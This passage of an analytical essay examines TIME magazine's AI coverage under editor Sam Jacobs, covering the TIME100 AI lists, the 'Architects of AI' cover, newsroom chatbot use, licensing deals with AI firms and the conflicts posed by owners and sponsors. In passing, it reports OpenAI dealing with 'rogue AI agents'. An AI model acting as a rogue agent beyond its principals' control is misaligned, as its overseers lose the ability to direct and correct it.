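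The strategy also depends on print. Jacobs says that print gives the cover its authority, and the cover's prestige helps sell everything else. But print advertising fell from 50 to 29 per cent of revenue in the two years to late 2024, and Sibley wants to reduce TIME's reliance on print further. Jacobs told Tobitt he was "confident" about print as a business and cited a special issue on the New York Knicks' championship in June 2026, one of TIME's best sellers in years.

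TIME gives percentages but rarely amounts, and MediaPost's *'Time' Raises The Ante* noted that the June 2025 memo contained "no actual dollar figures". The best outside indication of TIME's value comes from late 2024, when the Greek media company Antenna Group held early talks about buying it for around $150 million, according to CNBC's source in a report that NBC New York carried. That was about a fifth less than the Benioffs had paid six years earlier.

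## AI as a subject, a newsroom tool and a way to reach readers

Jacobs told Husni in June 2025 that TIME approaches artificial intelligence in three ways: as a subject to cover, as a tool for its staff and as a new way to get its journalism to readers. He put coverage "first and foremost".

Jacobs wants TIME to record the arrival of AI as other publications recorded earlier upheavals. He said *The Economist* did this in the nineteenth century, *Fortune* in the twentieth, and *Wired* when information technology spread. The comparison is a little generous, since all three were fairly young titles devoted to business or technology, while AI is one of many subjects for TIME. He also wants TIME to be a "bridge" between the people making decisions about AI and everyone else, a role a specialist magazine would struggle to fill because most of the public doesn't read it.

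### People as the subject

Jacobs's main argument about AI is that people decide how it is developed and used. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), his letter introducing the first TIME100 AI, he wrote that behind every advance are the hidden workers who make language models safer and the individuals who decide when and how to use the technology. He added that reporting on people and influence "is what TIME does best". The argument suits the magazine, which has profiled individuals since 1923.

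For that first list, editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources. They cut hundreds of nominations to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Naina Bajekal, an executive editor who led the work, said the staff wanted industry leaders, outsiders grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators using it on social problems. The youngest person on the list was Sneha Revanur, 18, who led a youth campaign for ethical AI. The list also included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that spring to speak about AI's dangers. Jacobs did not identify the sources or explain how the editors compared an executive's influence with a campaigner's.

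In his letter for the third edition, which TIME (2025) printed that September, Jacobs cited the market for AI researchers as evidence that individuals matter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly offered some researchers nine-figure deals, and Jacobs compared them to basketball stars. Companies probably wouldn't pay so much if they thought individuals were interchangeable.

The same letter also includes figures that suggest forces beyond any individual's control. Investment in computer equipment was growing nearly four times as fast as GDP. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was on the list, estimated that planned spending could reach 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Jacobs answered that many of the people on the list decide how to spend this money. They do, but competition limits their choice because an executive who spends less may lose to a rival.

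He took the argument furthest in December 2025, when TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. One of the covers recreated a famous photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam. According to the German broadcaster DW, it put eight people on the beam:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD
- Elon Musk of Tesla
- Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia
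- Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude
- Fei-Fei Li of World Labs

Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) pointed out that TIME could have chosen AI itself rather than its makers, as it had picked the personal computer in 1982. In his letter, which TIME (2025) published with the choice, Jacobs called the Architects the third in a series, after the computer and "You", the internet users whom TIME chose in 2006.

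Jacobs wrote in a letter that there would be "no turning back or opting out" of AI, but that each person could still help determine its future. He did not explain how anyone outside a handful of companies would do this, and in the same letter he described an extraordinary concentration of power among a few business leaders.

### Risk in the editor's letters

In 2023 Jacobs mostly reported other people's warnings about AI. He noted that a TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, had prompted discussion in the White House briefing room. The essay called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, but Jacobs did not summarise its argument or take a side. TIME published it on 29 March, two days after he became interim editor, and it is unclear from the date whether he had any part in commissioning it.

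Jacobs treated a second warning in much the same way. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacobs quoted the sentence, called it "startling" and noted that Altman had signed it. Days later TIME put online an issue with a cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. This shows that TIME took the possibility seriously, but not that Jacobs thought extinction was likely.

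By December 2025, Jacobs was describing AI's harms himself. In a letter that month, he wrote that AI systems drain resources and that jobs "are going poof". He also cited misinformation and large cyberattacks that need no human intervention, and called the economy's dependence on AI companies "a gamble of epic proportions". He did not mention extinction. He expected the technology to bring significant advances as well as greater inequality. The letter is also often admiring. He wrote that the new tools "can feel like magic" and listed medical research and better hurricane forecasts among the benefits.

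The next AI cover he wrote about presented the public's side. Jacobs explained in *The Story Behind TIME’s ‘The People vs. AI’ Cover* (2026) that the editors had noticed an "enthusiasm gap" between the industry and ordinary Americans while choosing the Architects. TIME correspondent Andrew Chow interviewed people who were pushing back, including a Texas pastor, nurses, filmmakers and parents whose child had grown attached to a chatbot before dying by suicide. Jacobs wrote that fears about data centres had already begun to shape elections in Georgia and Virginia. He asked whether a new political movement was forming, but did not say he would welcome one.

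That August he called the AI landscape "explosive and divisive", according to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). He also wrote that a growing coalition of politicians and advocates, including Senator Bernie Sanders and the union leader Liz Shuler, was warning about AI. According to the website The State of AI (2026), the critics on the list three years earlier had been researchers worrying in public, and now they included a senator, the head of a union federation and A.G. Sulzberger, whose newspaper company is suing OpenAI. Sanders told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence". That comes close to opting out, which Jacobs had ruled out in December, so people on his list disagree with him on a basic point.

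### A larger AI desk

On 31 August 2026 Jacobs and his executive editor, Alex Altman, announced what they called a significant investment in AI coverage. Their memo, which TIME (2026) published, named two new senior correspondents. Naomi Nix, who had covered Meta for *The Washington Post*, would report from Washington on regulation and the industry's political influence. Manisha Ganguly, an investigative reporter from *The Guardian*, would start in London in November, covering AI and national security. Harry Booth, already at TIME, would move to San Francisco in January 2027 to cover the AI companies.

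They join Chow in Washington and Billy Perrigo in London, which makes five reporters with AI as a main subject. Another correspondent, Charlie Campbell, contributes from Asia. Chow and Perrigo started TIME's AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, in 2025. Jacobs and Alex Altman planned to relaunch it within weeks and then publish it five days a week before the end of 2026. A daily newsletter would be the clearest step towards the role Jacobs described to Husni, because covers and annual lists appear too rarely to follow a field that changes every week.

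The memo promised both "access and accountability", which can conflict because a reporter who wants access again has a reason to write favourably. TIME had just published a cover story based on what the editors called unprecedented access to OpenAI, which is also TIME's business partner. The article wasn't especially flattering, though. According to The State of AI's summary, it described a company that had spent the year losing executives and dealing with rogue AI agents and a public backlash. Perrigo had also been the first to reveal OpenAI's use of low-paid Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, according to TIME's *In the Loop*.

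The list also contains reporting. For example, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, told TIME that Zuckerberg phoned him on a Sunday to talk him out of leaving Meta. Seventeen reporters have bylines on the 2026 edition.

### Chatbots in the newsroom

Jacobs told Husni that TIME's journalists use AI tools to work more efficiently. He gave examples from his own job, where he uses AI to check his budgets and forecasts, and joked that he would not have gone into journalism if he were good at maths.

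While preparing to interview Lisa Su on stage, Jacobs wanted to know what $1,000 invested in AMD before she became chief executive would now be worth. He said a Google search gave "terrible" results, while Claude's were "quite wonderful". He did not say whether he checked the answer against share prices. Such a check is easy, and it matters because chatbots can give a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

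He also uses ChatGPT or Claude as a "thought partner" for cover lines. For a cover that has no words yet, an editor might ask for expressions that contain a particular word. Jacobs stressed that the chatbots are not "writing the lines". An editor still chooses and writes the final words, but the suggestions affect which ideas the editor considers. This is a modest use of AI, since an editor could get most of the same help from a thesaurus and a colleague.

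Husni had opened by recalling that Sibley had embraced AI across the company while promising that its editors, reporters and writers would keep producing the content. Jacobs's examples are consistent with that promise, but they leave open harder questions, such as whether a reporter may use AI to summarise documents or produce a first draft, and what TIME would tell readers if one did.

### Partnerships, products and payment

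Jacobs thinks AI will matter most to the media as a way to distribute journalism and help people find it. By June 2025 TIME had partnerships with more than a dozen AI companies, and he said it had an agreement or was in talks with nearly every major one. TIME's journalism was available through ChatGPT, the search service Perplexity and Amazon's Alexa.

He doesn't regard dependence on these companies as new. Magazines have always relied on printers, the postal service and newsstands, and email depends on decisions by Google, Apple and Microsoft. This is a fair point about control, but unlike a newsstand, which sells the whole magazine, a chatbot can give readers the substance of an article without their needing to open it. TIME is less exposed to this than most publishers because so little of its revenue comes from page visits.

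Jacobs's best argument for using AI to reach readers is that an ordinary article is limited to one language and a fixed length. After he interviewed Donald Trump at the White House in 2025, TIME published a transcript, a feature and a fact-check, all with those limits. He would like readers to be able to ask questions in other languages and get answers based on TIME's thousands of articles about Trump.

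In 2024, TIME released a tool that answered questions about its Person of the Year articles. In summer 2025, it launched AI audio briefings with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. Later that year, it released the TIME AI Agent, which covers the magazine's whole archive, produces audio briefings and translates into 13 languages, according to a note by Jacobs in TIME (2025). Such a tool can misread an article or present an old one as current, and the mistake appears under TIME's name.

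For the 2025 TIME100 AI cover, TIME also let the artist Refik Anadol train his studio's AI system on more than 5,000 past covers.

Jacobs is less comfortable with AI companies that use TIME's work without asking. When Husni asked whether AI was a thief or a curator, he replied that it was "very likely both". He said TIME can see which companies' bots copy its website each day and which of them have a licence, but he did not name those without one. He called on all AI companies to "properly pay, properly cite" their sources, and argued that the companies need newsrooms to keep producing new information.

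Jacobs's model is the music industry, which file-sharing badly damaged before licensed streaming brought money back. The comparison is hopeful, but he admitted that music's recovery did not restore the old business. Publishers are also in a weaker position than record companies were, because an AI company can often find the same news in many places, while a listener who wants a particular song needs that recording. An exclusive interview is more like the song in this respect, which gives TIME another reason to value access.

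The terms of TIME's agreements are mostly private, so it's hard to judge whether TIME gets the fair payment Jacobs asks for. In his September 2025 letter, he wrote that the partnerships had helped make TIME one of the most cited sources on platforms such as ChatGPT. He gave no figures, and being cited doesn't mean that TIME gets paid.

That letter also shows how close TIME is to the companies it covers. Jacobs introduced Altman as one of the year's most influential people and then praised TIME's partnership with OpenAI. He did the same with Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had just hired, and Scale AI, the company Wang co-founded. Jacobs told readers about both partnerships, but he presented them as achievements rather than possible conflicts of interest.

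### The owners' investments and the sponsors

In his 2023 letter, Jacobs told readers that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI startups, and that Salesforce, which Marc Benioff runs, had also invested in AI companies. He wrote that TIME had disclosed these investments "where relevant", but he named no companies, so readers had to check individual entries to learn which people on the list had the owners' backing. He did not repeat the notice in either of his 2025 letters on AI, although TIME may have carried it in individual articles. The notice covered only investments, but Salesforce also sells AI software and so has a broader interest in how the public sees the technology.

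Benioff's answer to the conflict of interest is his 2018 promise to stay out of journalistic decisions, but he made it four years before ChatGPT appeared, when the conflict was much smaller. There is no public evidence that he has broken the promise over AI. Some of TIME's covers also count against the suspicion, since an owner trying to protect his AI investments would not obviously choose a cover about human extinction or one about people fighting data centres.

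Sponsors raise a more practical problem. In October 2025 TIME held a dinner in San Francisco for AI leaders, including people on that year's list. PepsiCo was the main partner, according to TIME's announcement (2025). The other partners were the IT company Cognizant, the venture capital firm General Catalyst and the chip company Qualcomm, all of which have business interests in AI. In 2026 the consultancy Deloitte was the list's main sponsor. The heads of Deloitte Consulting, Cognizant and Booking Holdings were due to speak at that September's dinner alongside people on the list.

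The State of AI made this criticism most carefully. Its writer had seen nothing to suggest that sponsors influence who gets chosen, and argued only that the list has "a second job", filling the room. The writer also noted that TIME asks industry leaders for recommendations, which partly measures whom the industry would like to see recognised.

Jacobs's general defence, that choosing the names takes editorial judgment, applies here too. Ayesha Javed, a senior editor for business and technology, led the selection in 2025 and 2026, and sponsors are unlikely to have suggested critics such as Sanders and Sulzberger. Naming the people who made recommendations, or at least saying how many work for AI companies, would answer the second point better than a general assurance.

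### The missing chip executives

TIME's 2026 list left out Jensen Huang and Lisa Su. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) called the omission inexplicable. Most of the leading AI models are trained on Nvidia's chips, and the company had just reported one of the largest quarterly results in American corporate history. Huang had been on every earlier edition. Nvidia's only representative in 2026 was its head of sustainability, Josh Parker. The actor Ben Affleck and the celebrity Paris Hilton also made the list.

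Su's absence was also odd because TIME had recently honored her several times. It made her its CEO of the Year in 2024, put her on that year's AI list and included her in the main TIME100 in 2025, according to the part of the article that Slashdot's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su Snubbed By TIME's 2026 List* (2026) reproduced. Eight months before the 2026 list, TIME had also named both her and Huang Architects of AI.

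A likely explanation is that TIME wanted new names. The summary above Jacobs's *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (2026) mentions "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". The year before, he noted that only 16 of the 100 people had appeared previously. But TIME can't have strictly required new names, because Altman and Musk were on both the 2025 and 2026 lists. Of the eight Architects on the beam, at least three (Altman, Musk and Amodei) made the 2026 list, and at least four (Huang, Su, Zuckerberg and Hassabis) did not.

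Jacobs gave a better clue in the letter, published four days before the criticism. He wrote that the list reflects the year's "key storylines" and the people TIME thinks are doing the most to drive them. The returning names he mentioned had new stories. Musk had taken an AI company public, and Amodei had clashed with the Pentagon. On this reading, Huang lost his place because his story had grown but not changed much.

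Favoring new people each year is a reasonable way to edit a magazine, but it doesn't fit the list's title. Readers who see "the 100 most influential people in AI" will assume that someone who drops off has lost influence, and Huang plainly had not. TIME also has a commercial reason to favor new people, since they bring new contacts and new guests for its events. It could remove much of the confusion by telling readers that it sometimes leaves out people who have already been on the list.
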